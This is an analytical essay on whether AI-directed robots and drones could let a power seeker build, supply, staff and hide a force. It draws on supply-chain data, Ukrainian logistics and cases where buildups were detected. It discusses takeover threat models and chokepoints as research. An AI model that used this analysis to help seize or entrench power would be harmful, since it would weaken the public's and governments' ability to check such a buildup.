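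Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that even very capable AI might not be enough, because robots also need better bodies. An average man can lift about 20 kilograms with each hand, but one of the most advanced robot hands can lift four kilograms. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while a robot hand from Unitree has 94 touch sensors.

A reader of the magazine replied that people learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot in hours, so an AI that couldn't do the same would hardly be superintelligent. This argument is stronger for factories than for police work, because engineers can design a factory around clumsy robot hands, for example by putting bigger knobs on the machines, as Lee suggests. An industrial explosion could therefore start with robots that would be very bad at searching a house.

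### When AI could do without people

Self-sufficient AI is a further step because machines would have to do every task, including the last 5%. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra tests for this by asking whether the AIs could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would have to repair power lines, replace worn-out buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch those into chips. To keep growing, they would need new sources of energy and raw materials as the old ones ran out.

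Cotra wrote in January 2026 that this might happen within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median guess was 50 years, with a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens. He thought that even after somebody built a robot with all the abilities of a human body, getting 100 million or more cheap, durable copies into use would take another 10 to 20 years.

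The disagreement is largely about whether progress in software carries over to the physical world. In a later post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes the point where machines can just barely keep an activity going without people from the point where people would only get in the way. She expects AI to reach the first point in AI research within a couple of years, and the second perhaps three years after that. She argues that an AI that far ahead could learn mining or electrical engineering from very little data, so the main remaining task would be making enough machines for it to operate. Lee expects things in the physical world to take longer than they first seem to, based on his experience writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots.

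They largely agree on what evidence to watch for:

- **Robot hands:** Cotra wants a graph of how fast they are improving, and to know whether $100 million would buy a really good one.
- **General-purpose robot software:** She would expect a longer wait if it stopped improving for the next couple of years.
- **People in the supply chain:** She would track how many of the jobs behind AI, from power plants to chip factories, machines take over.
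- **Humanoids:** Lee would look at their number, price and ease of repair. He says that a rapid rise in numbers would be a sign that he is wrong, even if the robots were not very good.

By Lee's own test, a 432 percent rise in robot shipments is some evidence against his view. But buyers mostly wanted them for entertainment, research and collecting data, so the robots are not yet replacing many workers. Lee also expects specialized robots to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest. If so, an industrial explosion could come well before AI is self-sufficient, and a power seeker whose factories were 95 percent automated would still have to persuade or frighten people into doing the other 5 percent of the work.

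### Who would own the robots

For premise 3 it matters whose robots are multiplying. Binder gives a simple formula for a new robot sector that grows alongside an ordinary economy. If investors put a share *s* of yearly national output *Y* into it, and it reinvests everything it makes at growth rate *g*, then after *t* years its stock of machines and factories is worth

*K* = (*sY* ÷ *g*) × (e^(*gt*) − 1)

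If investors put in 13 percent of output, about what the United States now spends on buildings and equipment, the robot sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years, compared with about 12 years if they put in 0.1 percent. Binder concludes that the size of the first investment hardly matters, since even a tiny one eventually leads to an explosion.

The formula is less encouraging for a power seeker, because if two investors grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. A company that invested 0.1 percent of American output, or roughly $30 billion a year, would always have 1/130 as many robots and factories as a country that invested 13 percent. Even if the company doubled its robots and factories every seven months and the country took 14, the company would need about nine years to catch up. Meanwhile, the government could tax the company, copy its methods or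 take it over.

The comparison is too favorable to governments because most of that 13 percent is private investment, and a government can use private factories only through taxes, contracts or the law. A company with a long lead could come to own most of the country's robots if nobody broke it up, and it would then be a large investor competing with the state. But its factories would stand on land that the state polices, and the slow first doubling would give officials several years to notice how much of industry it controlled.

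Countries could pull ahead of one another much faster than a private group could pull ahead of its own government. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles yearly means four times the production. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, and whether authoritarian governments might lose the race to build the best AI but win the industrial one. China already makes most of the world's humanoids. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) uses IDC's figure, while Koetsier gives 95 percent, perhaps because one figure counts robots shipped within China and the other counts robots from Chinese makers.

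A state also has a stronger reason than a company to keep reinvesting. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy all these goods if the economy doubled every month, since nobody needs a new car every other day. Another replied that countries could have arms races, which can get expensive without limit.

An industrial explosion would also strengthen rulers against their own people. Binder argues that governments answer to the public partly because they need its taxes and soldiers, and he compares a fully automated state to one that is funded by oil and can ignore its population. Drones cannot break a general strike, but a strike would do little harm to a ruler whose robots unloaded the ships. Whoever already ran the state when the robots arrived would benefit most, and could have ordered them openly to build houses and power plants.

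## Where the parts for drones and robots come from

A ruler can order robots openly and still not get them if nobody will sell the motors, batteries and chips they need. Some of these parts are chokepoints, meaning they have so few suppliers that those suppliers can stop everyone else's production. If outsiders control enough chokepoints, they can stop a buildup by refusing to sell, which would make premise 3 (the machines take years to build) and premise 5 (others would stop the buildup) considerably stronger.

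### The parts one by one

A small attack drone has four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio link and circuit boards that steer it and feed power to the motors. Nearly every drone on either side of the war in Ukraine contains parts or materials from China (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, *The Drone Supply Chain War*, 2025). A humanoid robot needs larger versions of most of these parts and also needs gearboxes. Unitree's G1 has 23 to 43 motorized joints, depending on the version. Each is driven by an actuator, a unit that combines a motor, gears and sensors.

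The table gives a recent market share for each part and roughly how long a new supplier would take to start up. The battery figure comes from the International Energy Agency, the gearbox figure from the manufacturer Nabtesco, and the chip figure from the research firm TrendForce. The magnet share comes from Australian Mining Review's *China suspends ban on exports to US* (2025). The figures for drones and thermal cameras come from Tollast's RUSI study *Drones* (2025) and the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, for which a Ukrainian research center surveyed 30 manufacturers in 2025.

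| Part | Leading producer | Date | Time to add a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery cells | China, over 75 percent | 2024 | About three years |
| Neodymium magnets | China, over 90 percent | 2025 | Two to three years, longer for mines and refineries |
| Small drones and their parts, including motors and radios | China, about 80 percent | 2024 | A year or two for motors and radios |
| Thermal cameras | China, about 90 percent of those sold in Ukraine | 2025 | A year or two, with imported sensors |
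| Gearboxes for large industrial robots | Nabtesco of Japan, about 60 percent | Mid-2020s | Up to a decade |
| Chips made under contract | TSMC of Taiwan, about 70 percent by revenue | 2025 | Four years or more |

Motors are easier to make than magnets. Hobbyists can build a motor by hand, and the head of an American drone company told Tollast that the hard part is making 10,000 identical ones at an acceptable price. Making the magnets requires a specialized factory. Neo Performance Materials, a Canadian company, began building one in Estonia in 2023 and opened it in September 2025. MP Materials, the main American producer, made its first trial magnets in Texas nearly three years after breaking ground.

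Battery makers can take even longer, and some fail. Northvolt, which was supposed to end European carmakers' reliance on Asian batteries, made its first cell in Sweden in late 2021 and went bankrupt in 2025 without coming near its planned output. Switching to an existing supplier is quicker. When China cut off battery supplies to the American drone maker Skydio in late 2024, Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone and expected to have other suppliers by the following spring.

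China itself used to depend on Japanese firms, which long dominated the market for the compact, precise gearboxes that robot joints need. Chinese competitors such as Leaderdrive spent about a decade catching up, and Chinese robot makers can now buy many of their gears at home.

The chips that steer small drones are too common to ration because they are cheap, older designs that also go into household appliances. A leading maker, the European company STMicroelectronics, now has some of them made in China, and a Chinese firm sells a close competitor. In a 2024 survey that Tollast cites, 44 percent of the American companies asked could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories.

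Robots that see and plan for themselves need better chips, and many humanoids, including some of Unitree's, carry a small Nvidia computer. The factories for these chips are very hard to copy. TSMC took more than four years to get from announcing its Arizona plant, in May 2020, to volume production there in late 2024. But the world makes more than a billion smartphones a year, each with a fairly advanced processor, so ten million robots would use only a small part of existing capacity. Chips limit the data centers that train and run AI much more than they limit the drones and robots that AI might control. A ruler in China would face the tightest limit, because the United States and its allies restrict Chinese access to the best chips and to the machines that make them.

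### China's magnet controls since April 2025

In April 2025, in retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, China began requiring export licenses for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. Two of the seven, dysprosium and terbium, help neodymium magnets keep their strength when a motor gets hot. Buyers had few alternatives. China mines over half the world's rare earths and does almost all of the processing, according to *China issues first batch of streamlined rare earth licences*.

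Exporters had to apply separately for each shipment, and approvals were slow. In May, China's magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford stopped making its Explorer in Chicago for a week, and Suzuki paused production of a small car in Japan. *China Issues First Batch of Expanded Rare-Earth Licenses*, a Reuters report, says that the shortages gave Beijing "enormous leverage" in trade talks with Washington. An export control on one part interrupted production in other countries within two months.

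On October 9, 2025, China announced much broader rules, which covered products containing even traces of certain rare earths, according to Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025). China also announced controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Most of this never took effect, because China suspended the new rules for a year after Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of the month. The law firm Pillsbury lists six suspended announcements, all from October. The licensing system from April stayed in place.

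China did make that system easier for some buyers. Fortune (2025) summarizes the White House's account of the deal, under which China would issue general licenses for the benefit of American users and their suppliers. A general license covers a year of shipments to one customer instead of a single shipment. China issued the first ones in December 2025, and the magnet maker JL Mag received them for nearly all of its customers. Carmakers' suppliers were among the first to benefit.

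Since then, China has restricted magnet sales to some countries more than others. Its total exports set a record in the first half of 2026 while it held back sales to the United States and, from January, to Japan, according to Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026). In July, Japan received 111 tonnes, less than half as much as a year earlier, while China's total exports fell by only 3.6 percent (News On Japan, *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*). The United States received 512 tonnes in August, down 13 percent from a year earlier (MiningMX, *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit*, 2026). Exports to Japan recovered to 212 tonnes that month, but China Economic Review's *Japan’s rare earth imports see continued decline as China’s trade limits continue* (2026) reports that Japan's imports of unwrought tungsten from China fell by almost 95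 percent.

China has been extending the truce for shorter periods. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on November 9, 2026, China extended the suspension of the October rules by only two months, to January 10. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that China also extended the suspension of separate curbs on selling gallium, germanium (used in thermal camera lenses) and antimony to the United States, until January 27.

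Production outside China has grown, but far too slowly to make up for the loss if China cut off exports. Tollast wrote in November 2025 that Europe expected to produce 2,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets that year, with the first orders going to the car industry. At the August 2026 rate, China ships that much to the United States in about four months. One expert told Tollast that drone makers could insist on non-Chinese magnets but would pay ten times as much. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to back a second MP Materials factory, which is due to start up in 2028. Until then, China can probably cause a shortage almost anywhere it chooses.

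### Drone parts, and how far Ukraine has replaced them

China limited drone sales well before it limited magnets. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's camera drones, stopped selling directly to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022. In 2023 the Chinese government banned exports of some larger drones to both countries and required licenses for drone engines, thermal cameras and certain radio equipment. In September 2024 it restricted flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and cameras, which make up most of a small drone.

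These limits hurt Ukraine less than one might expect from the list. After DJI's decision, the price of its Mavic 3 drone rose only from about $2,600 to $2,900, because Ukrainians could still buy it from resellers. Some parts tripled in price, and 12 of the 30 manufacturers that the Snake Island Institute surveyed reported delays in deliveries from China. But the head of Vyriy, one of the manufacturers surveyed, has said that buying through third countries adds only 1 or 2 percent to the price and that the delays are a bigger problem. Ukraine's drone output still kept growing quickly.

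Russia had even better access to parts, because China enforced the rules unevenly and Russian buyers had more money. The founder of the Ukrainian company TAF Drones was negotiating to buy a Chinese factory's entire output of 100,000 motors a month when Russian buyers bought the factory. Kohanets reports in *Chinese Components Dominate Russian Drones Used Against Ukraine, Says Intelligence Report* that Ukrainian intelligence found that 60 to 65 percent of the components in Russian drones were Chinese.

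Ukraine has replaced many Chinese parts, but a popular statistic exaggerates how many. China's share of Ukraine's drone-part imports by value fell from almost 90 percent in early 2024 to about 38 percent in the first half of 2025. Defence24 misreports the 38 percent as the share of Chinese components inside Ukrainian drones. The import figure leaves out parts made in Ukraine, and it may count Chinese parts bought through European resellers as European. Of 30 manufacturers surveyed, 29 still bought something from China.

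Savchii, Kostiuk and colleagues give a better measure in a later study from the same institute. They estimated how much of each part in Ukrainian drones came from Ukrainian firms in late 2025 and how much could come from them within a year.

| Part | Made in Ukraine | Possible within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85 percent | 100 percent |
| Control radios | 70 percent | 100 percent |
| Analog video transmitters | 55 percent | 100 percent |
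| Flight controllers and speed controllers | 25 percent | 75 percent |
| Thermal cameras | 14 percent | 90 percent |
| Motors | 12 percent | 50 percent |

The manufacturers supplied these estimates themselves and had reason to be optimistic, since they wanted government support. Parts made in Ukraine may also still depend on Chinese components. The motors mostly contain Chinese magnets and bearings, and the battery packs mostly contain Chinese cells. Flight controllers commonly use the same Chinese chip to show height and speed on the pilot's screen, because no Western or Japanese company makes an affordable equivalent.

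By March 2026, Ukraine could make drones with no parts imported from China, according to a New York Times report that DroneXL (2026) summarized. Defence24 says mass production this way would still cost too much. In June, manufacturers told RBC-Ukraine that Chinese parts still made up as much as 40 percent of components at some companies, and that getting a steady supply was harder than finding parts.

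In 2025, a flight controller and speed controller that met American rules against Chinese parts cost more than $180 together, while a comparable Chinese set cost $70. The difference adds more than $110 to the cost of a $500 drone, or more than $1.1 billion for ten million drones. A leading AI company could afford this, but it would have to find suppliers able to make ten million sets.

Ukraine's own tax policy causes part of its dependence. It lets finished drone parts in tax-free but taxes raw materials such as motor magnets, so importing a Chinese motor can be cheaper than making one. Savchii and colleagues write that Ukrainian firms need more capacity to win big contracts, but need the contracts to pay for that capacity. Ukraine also has a problem that a country at peace would not. Russian missile strikes keep much of its industry in small workshops, which makes it harder to match Chinese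 prices, according to the Kyiv Independent.

### Two figures for China's share of humanoids

Chinese companies made 95 percent of humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and customers in China bought about 78 percent of the robots, by IDC's count, as Koetsier explains. Estimates of the Chinese makers' share go as high as 97 percent.

The 97 percent figure also refers to robots from Chinese makers. It comes from Smart Analytics Global, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026). Counterpoint Research's count is consistent with this, because the top five makers in it are all Chinese and together shipped 86 percent of the total.

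The higher figure matters more for control over supply. IDC's two shares imply that Chinese firms also made at least three-quarters of the robots sold outside China. A power seeker who wanted humanoids in bulk would therefore have to buy them from Chinese companies or wait for others to build factories.

### What the veto is worth

A private group that wanted an army of robots would have to buy parts from companies in several countries, and any of those countries' governments could stop it. Usually the group's own government could do so more easily by sending the police. Foreign suppliers matter most when that government cannot act or when the person seeking power already runs it. An American president who wanted a million robots for illegal purposes would not have to worry about the police, but would probably still need magnets from China.

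China might not refuse to sell these parts to a foreign power seeker. It has used its control over them to win concessions on tariffs and to put pressure on Japan, and it has let its companies supply Russia's war effort. A power seeker who offered China something it wanted, such as a free hand over Taiwan, might get the magnets.

The states that control the chokepoints would gain the most. Withholding magnets, batteries or motors would not stop a Chinese leader from building robots, because China makes its own. The United States and its allies have a similar hold over advanced chips, and withholding those would slow the AI that directs the robots more than the production of the robots themselves. If machines ever start building machines on a large scale, China would already have most of the industries they need.

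A supplier's veto is also weaker when the buyer needs only a small quantity. If a small attack drone contains 50 grams of magnets, ten million drones would need 500 tonnes. That is about what China shipped to the United States in August 2026, and less than 0.3 percent of the more than 200,000 tonnes China makes in a year. About 25 trucks could carry it, and a buyer could store it in one warehouse years in advance. China could not keep that amount from a determined buyer without cutting off whole countries.

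Production of humanoids is easier to block. At 3 kilograms of magnets each, within the usual range of estimates, a million humanoids would need 3,000 tonnes, or half a year of Chinese shipments to the United States at the August rate. Ten million would need almost five years of shipments. A builder could switch to ordinary iron-based magnets, but these are weaker and make motors heavier. The extra weight is a serious problem for machines that fly or walk, but less so for a wheeled robot guarding a gate.

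Ukraine shows how much a determined state can do under partial Chinese restrictions when it has allies to buy from and a war to motivate its engineers. China never imposed a complete cutoff, so this case does not show what would happen under one. A private group would have fewer allies than Ukraine, and governments could look for its suppliers and shut them down.

Better AI could help such a group design around missing parts, but it would help less with refining rare earths, which needs large plants, chemicals and environmental permits. Refusing to sell therefore works best early, when the builder has no stockpile and no substitutes. It cannot disarm a force that already has its machines, though those machines will still need batteries and replacement motors.

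## The people, fuel and spare parts behind an automated force

Batteries and motors are part of sustainment, which means the repair, spare parts, fuel, charging, transport and staff that keep a force working. The first half of premise 4 is that a power seeker's robots would need sustainment constantly, and the second half concerns the data centers behind them. The first half is right, but repair is a large problem for the robots, while electricity is a small one.

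### Fighters and the people behind them

Armies call the ratio of fighting troops to support troops the tooth-to-tail ratio. *The Other End of the Spear* (McGrath, 2007) sorts American forces since 1917 by what each unit did. In 1918, 53 percent of the Army's troops in France had combat jobs. By April 1945 the share in Europe was down to 39 percent. Supply and other support troops, including those who fueled and repaired trucks and tanks, rose only from 39 to 45 percent of the force, while headquarters staff doubled from 8 to 16 percent.

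In January 2005, 40 percent of the soldiers in Iraq had combat jobs. The share falls to one in four when the count includes the Army's some 58,000 civilian contractors and the about 30,000 troops it kept at bases in Kuwait.

Some military support work exists only because soldiers are human. In Iraq, about 15 percent of the force, counting contractors, ran camps, kitchens and other services that robots would not use. Robots would still need mechanics, drivers and warehouses, all of which would need guarding. Two combat brigades in Iraq did little except protect large bases.

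The force ratios for holding a country already include support personnel. Of the 13.26 troops and police per 1,000 inhabitants in his earlier study, McGrath estimates that at least 4.1 must do police work. In a country of 50 million, that is about 205,000 out of 663,000, so a power seeker would not have to build a patrol robot for every soldier in that total.

### The staff of an unmanned patrol

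The American military has been taking crews out of aircraft for longer than anyone else, with its large drones. It counts these drones in combat air patrols. One patrol keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock, which takes about four aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges* gives about 170 people for one Predator or Reaper patrol and about 260 for one by the larger Global Hawk. The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists more than 200 people, only 28 of them pilots and sensor operators.

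Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* breaks the number down using a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. A Predator patrol needed 76 people for maintenance and 52 to analyze the video and other data it gathered. The board explained that the Air Force had rushed the drones into service, used them in unplanned ways, and then added staff to work around their limitations.

Comparing the sizes of drone units and crewed aircraft units can be misleading. Major General Michael McCurry, who ran the U.S. Army's aviation school, complained in 2023 that "our 'unmanned' formations are larger than our manned formations", according to The Droning Company's *Army* (2023). A company flying Gray Eagle drones had at least 135 people, while an Apache helicopter company had just over 30. But the Apache company relies on mechanics from a separate unit, and its helicopters cannot stay in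 the air all day as a Gray Eagle can.

AI could now do much of the 52 analysts' work and perhaps most of the flying. The 76 maintainers, 19 for each of the four aircraft, would still be needed.

### One team for each drone

Small drones need fewer people each, but there are far more of them. A drone commander says in Kyiv Post's *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* that the basic Ukrainian team is a pilot, a spotter and a technician. Flying six FPV drones at once takes six such teams, someone to coordinate them and at least one reconnaissance team to find targets, according to the drone maker RSI Europe.

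Getting the team into position also takes work. The Pulitzer Center, an American journalism foundation, describes crews in late 2025 setting out almost a day before their shift, with a small ground robot carrying their equipment. They walked the last 5 to 12 kilometers, which could take from a few hours to three days.

Ukraine is trying to have each pilot handle more drones. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* describes a unit in which one operator controls a raid by five heavy drones. Sine Engineering, a software company quoted in the article, makes a product that lets a reconnaissance drone fly to its observation point and back while the pilot only turns the camera. These are still exceptions. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* that each additional drone generally requires another operator.

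### Ground robots as supply trucks

Ukraine's ground robots are the best available test of whether machines can do an army's logistics, because most of them carry supplies or bring back the wounded. *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) gives official counts of 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January, 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August. Farrell reports 31,398 missions in October, or about 1,000 a day, though that count includes some strike and reconnaissance missions. At this pace the number doubles in a little over four months. Units earn points toward new equipment for every mission they log, so better record-keeping may explain some of the rise.

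The most enthusiastic units now use robots for most of their frontline deliveries. One colonel puts his brigade's share at 70 percent, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a battalion commander's figure of about 80 percent for the Third Army Corps. Bidochko reports up to 90 percent for a regiment that specializes in unmanned systems. These figures come from officers describing their own units, which are among the most robotized in the army. The defense ministry wants robots to make all frontline deliveries this year, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026).

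However, frontline logistics covers only the last stretch of the supply route. Trucks still bring goods to distribution points in the rear, and people load the robots. A reporter for the German broadcaster DW watched soldiers near Kupiansk hurriedly load food, fuel and quadcopters at midnight, with enemy drones circling five kilometers away. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots delivered 300 tons a month at the start of 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier but still only about one large truckload a day.

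Ground robots near Kupiansk that used to complete 12 to 15 missions now manage three or four before drones or mines destroy them, a commander told Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*. That cannot be typical of the whole front, because at that rate October's missions would have used up about 9,000 robots. Ukraine may receive 50,000 in 2026, or about 4,200 a month, according to Griessel (2026), in *Ukrainian Troops Are Getting Tons Of War Robots*. Unless the army was running down its stock, the average robot must have completed at least seven missions.

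Figures from manufacturers need separate treatment, since a company that sells replacements has no reason to play losses down. The chief executive of Tencore, which makes ground robots, said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five a day. He was repeating what a customer told him, though the figure fits the commander's account.

Counts of Russian losses are less reliable. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the Ukrainian General Staff had counted 3,213 losses since 2022. Losses in one year cannot exceed losses in the whole war, so the two numbers must measure different things, perhaps hits and confirmed kills.

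Outsiders also disagree more than manufacturers and the army do about whether the robots work as one fleet. Griessel thinks the lack of standardization makes them hard to operate at scale, while Bidochko says common standards let more than 200 manufacturers supply "what increasingly functions as a single fleet". Mixed fleets need more kinds of spare parts and more training, so someone seeking power would do better to buy one model.

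The robots have mainly saved lives. One soldier was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces or the terrain stopped six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back. But RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) says remote control does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Another Lowy Institute article, from 2025, says a ground-robot mission typically needs a team of soldiers to supervise and support it.

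### What 100,000 patrol robots would need

Suppose a power seeker has 100,000 wheeled patrol robots in a quiet country. Nobody has run such a fleet, so the following numbers are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for a mid-sized machine:

- Each robot works 12 hours a day and draws 500 watts on average, or 6 kilowatt-hours a day.
- Charging wastes 15 percent of the electricity.
- A battery holds 4 kilowatt-hours and wears out after 1,000 full charges.
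- A robot breaks down once every 500 working hours.
- A repair takes six hours of human work, including fetching the robot.
- Technicians work eight hours a day, 220 days a year.

The electricity comes to 100,000 × 6 ÷ 0.85, or about 706,000 kilowatt-hours a day, which is about what 24,000 American homes use. If the grid failed, diesel generators could produce that much from about 200,000 liters of fuel a day, which seven tanker trucks could carry.

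Each robot uses one and a half full charges a day, or 548 a year, so the fleet wears out about 55,000 batteries a year, or 150 a day. A year's supply contains as many cells as roughly 3,700 electric cars. A power seeker could buy these batteries without straining the world's supply, and could store some in advance.

Repairing breakdowns takes much more work. The fleet works 1.2 million hours a day, so at one failure per 500 hours, 2,400 robots break down every day. That figure depends heavily on the assumed failure rate.

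| Working hours between breakdowns | Repairs per day | Technicians employed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,000 | 15,000 |
| 500 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 750 |

There is little evidence about which row is right. The robot that held a Ukrainian position for weeks needed servicing every 48 hours, according to the Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*. At that interval, 100,000 robots would need 50,000 service visits a day. But that robot was firing a machine gun in a war zone, and one that rolls along pavements should need much less servicing.

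Repairs also require spare parts. If each repair uses one motor or circuit board weighing two kilograms, the repairs in the middle row would use 876,000 parts a year, or about 1,750 tonnes. A builder could stockpile a year's supply, provided it correctly predicted which parts would fail.

Three thousand technicians are far fewer than the people the robots replace. Patrolling 1.2 million hours a day on foot would take about 250,000 people on the same working schedule. But if each robot needed its own remote operator, as most Ukrainian drones do, the power seeker would need about 250,000 operators and would save no labor. So nearly all the saving in people comes from software that can patrol without an operator, which is also where better AI would help most.

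The example also assumes that people leave the robots alone. If residents wrecked 1% of the robots each day, the power seeker would lose 1,000 a day and have to replace the entire fleet more than three times a year. The loss rate for robots near Kupiansk is far higher. A hostile population would therefore require a larger force and make that force much harder to supply.

### Robots that look after robots

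The obvious reply is that robots could also do the repair, transport and charging. Some of this already happens.

| Task | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Charging | Robots, at docks |
| Ordering parts and scheduling repairs | Mostly software |
| Picking parts in a warehouse | Robots, where the building suits them |
| Driving parts to depots | People, with self-driving vehicles in some cities |
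| Loading and unloading | Mostly people |
| Fetching a robot that has fallen or stalled | People |
| Tracing a fault and replacing a part | People |

The tasks in the last three rows involve handling awkward objects in unfamiliar places, which robots still do badly. The Phantom MK-1 humanoids that Ukraine tried could not get up after a fall, let alone carry another robot to a workshop. Repair is also harder than factory assembly, because the parts are dirty, bent or stuck, and no two broken robots are quite alike.

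In principle, robots that repair robots need not lead to an endless regress. If a repair takes *t* hours of robot work and a robot runs for *T* hours between breakdowns, the share of all working hours that goes into repair is

share = *t* ÷ *T*

The robots would also have to repair each other. Suppose they take five times as long as people, or 30 hours per repair. If each robot broke down every 500 hours, the fleet would spend 6 percent of its time on repairs, which is sustainable. With a breakdown every 100 hours it would spend 30 percent, and if repairs took longer than the interval between breakdowns, the fleet would gradually stop working. This assumes that the repairs succeed, but robots that managed only about half of a set of household chores would probably break some of what they tried to mend.

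Designers could make repairs easier by building robots from a few large modules. Someone would only need to unclip a broken wheel unit and attach another, and the broken unit could go back to a factory. Lee's worry that repair costs will hold back the growth of robots applies less to machines designed this way. But this would take a redesign, as well as some years of field use to find out which parts break, and superior AI cannot skip all of that use.

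Until then, a modest number of people directed by AI could fill the gap. The technicians need not be experts, because software can diagnose a fault from the robot's records and guide a car mechanic through the repair with a camera and an earpiece. They also need not be very loyal. Most of the contractors in Iraq worked for wages, and a mechanic who replaces wheel motors in a depot does not have to arrest neighbors. A ruler might find 3,000 such people much more easily than 200,000 willing to make arrests.

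The technicians would still have some power over the ruler. If 3,000 technicians were spread over 200 depots, each depot would have about 15, and a few who quit or secretly fitted faulty parts could disable the patrols in a whole district. Software could spot a technician whose repairs kept failing, but the ruler would have to find a replacement from the same small pool. Once the stockpile ran out, the ruler would also need the workers in the factories that make the motors and chips, who are far more numerous.

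## Whether a military buildup can be hidden

Mechanics and factory workers can quit or sabotage a ruler's machines, and they can also tell a reporter or the police what they are building. Premise 5 is that others would see a buildup and stop it. Outsiders usually find large sites when they are looking for them, often within months, but they have been much worse at stopping what they found.

### The traces a buildup leaves

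Anyone who builds a large force of drones or robots leaves traces that different people are in a position to notice.

| Trace | Who might notice |
|---|---|
| Cleared land, new buildings, trucks | Neighbors, planning officials, analysts of satellite images |
| Heavy use of electricity | Grid operators, energy regulators |
| Bulk orders of motors, batteries or explosives | Suppliers, export control officers, police |
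| Hiring | Recruits, unions, local journalists |
| Shipping | Port workers, customs officers |
| Test flights | Neighbors, aviation authorities, the air force |
| Insiders with doubts | Police, journalists, foreign intelligence agencies |

Intelligence agencies once had the best satellite images to themselves. Companies now sell images to anyone, and Epoch AI has used them to map the world's largest data centers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, its staff find leads in news stories, company announcements and social media, then check the images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They also read the air-quality permits that American companies need for diesel generators. They estimate how much power a site's computers use by measuring the cooling equipment and counting its fans. Where they had another figure for comparison, their estimates were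 77 to 118 percent of it.

Watchers also have time to do this work. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to a gigawatt of power capacity ranged from one to 3.6 years.

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered only 46 percent of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 percent. Some of the gap is deliberate, since its staff mostly leave out sites that opened before 2024. The rest comes from sites under 100 megawatts, local governments that do not put permits online, and buildings without visible cooling equipment. Few of the owners were trying to hide their sites. Even at sites they have studied closely, the staff sometimes cannot tell which company is using the chips, and photographs cannot show what the company is using them for.

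### Fordow, the silo fields and Alabuga

After the world learned in 2002 that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, American and allied intelligence agencies expected a second one, and they eventually found it at Fordow, near the city of Qom. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), officials said the plant would hold about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to supply a power station but enough for a bomb or two a year.

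Brannan (2009) used commercial satellite images to date the start of construction to between June 2006 and June 2007. Iran declared the plant to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, on September 21, 2009, after learning that the plant was no longer secret, according to the American officials. The public found out 27 to 39 months after work began. That was still early enough to matter, because inspectors who visited in October found no centrifuges yet and Iran planned to start the plant in 2011, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009).

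Academics found China's new missile silos without secret information. Lewis and Eveleth (2021) reported in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that Eveleth had identified 120 silos under construction near Yumen, in the northwestern desert. Digging began in March 2020, but most of it happened after February 2021, and The Washington Post published the discovery on June 30, 2021. Eveleth recognized the shelters over the holes because China had used the same kind at a missile training area. The field covers about 700 square miles and one high-resolution image covers about 30, so the discovery depended on a company that photographs wide areas almost daily at lower resolution.

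Weeks later, the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, announced a second missile silo field near Hami, where work had begun less than five months earlier. Analysts found a third field in August, and *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (Bugos and Masterson, 2021) put the total at 250 or more silos.

This is weaker evidence for premise 5 than it looks, because the silos are "clearly being built to be discovered", according to The New York Times' *A 2nd New Nuclear Missile Base for China* (2021). The images also could not show how many silos would hold missiles. Jeffrey Lewis suspected that China would move a small number of missiles among many silos, and Eveleth was undecided.

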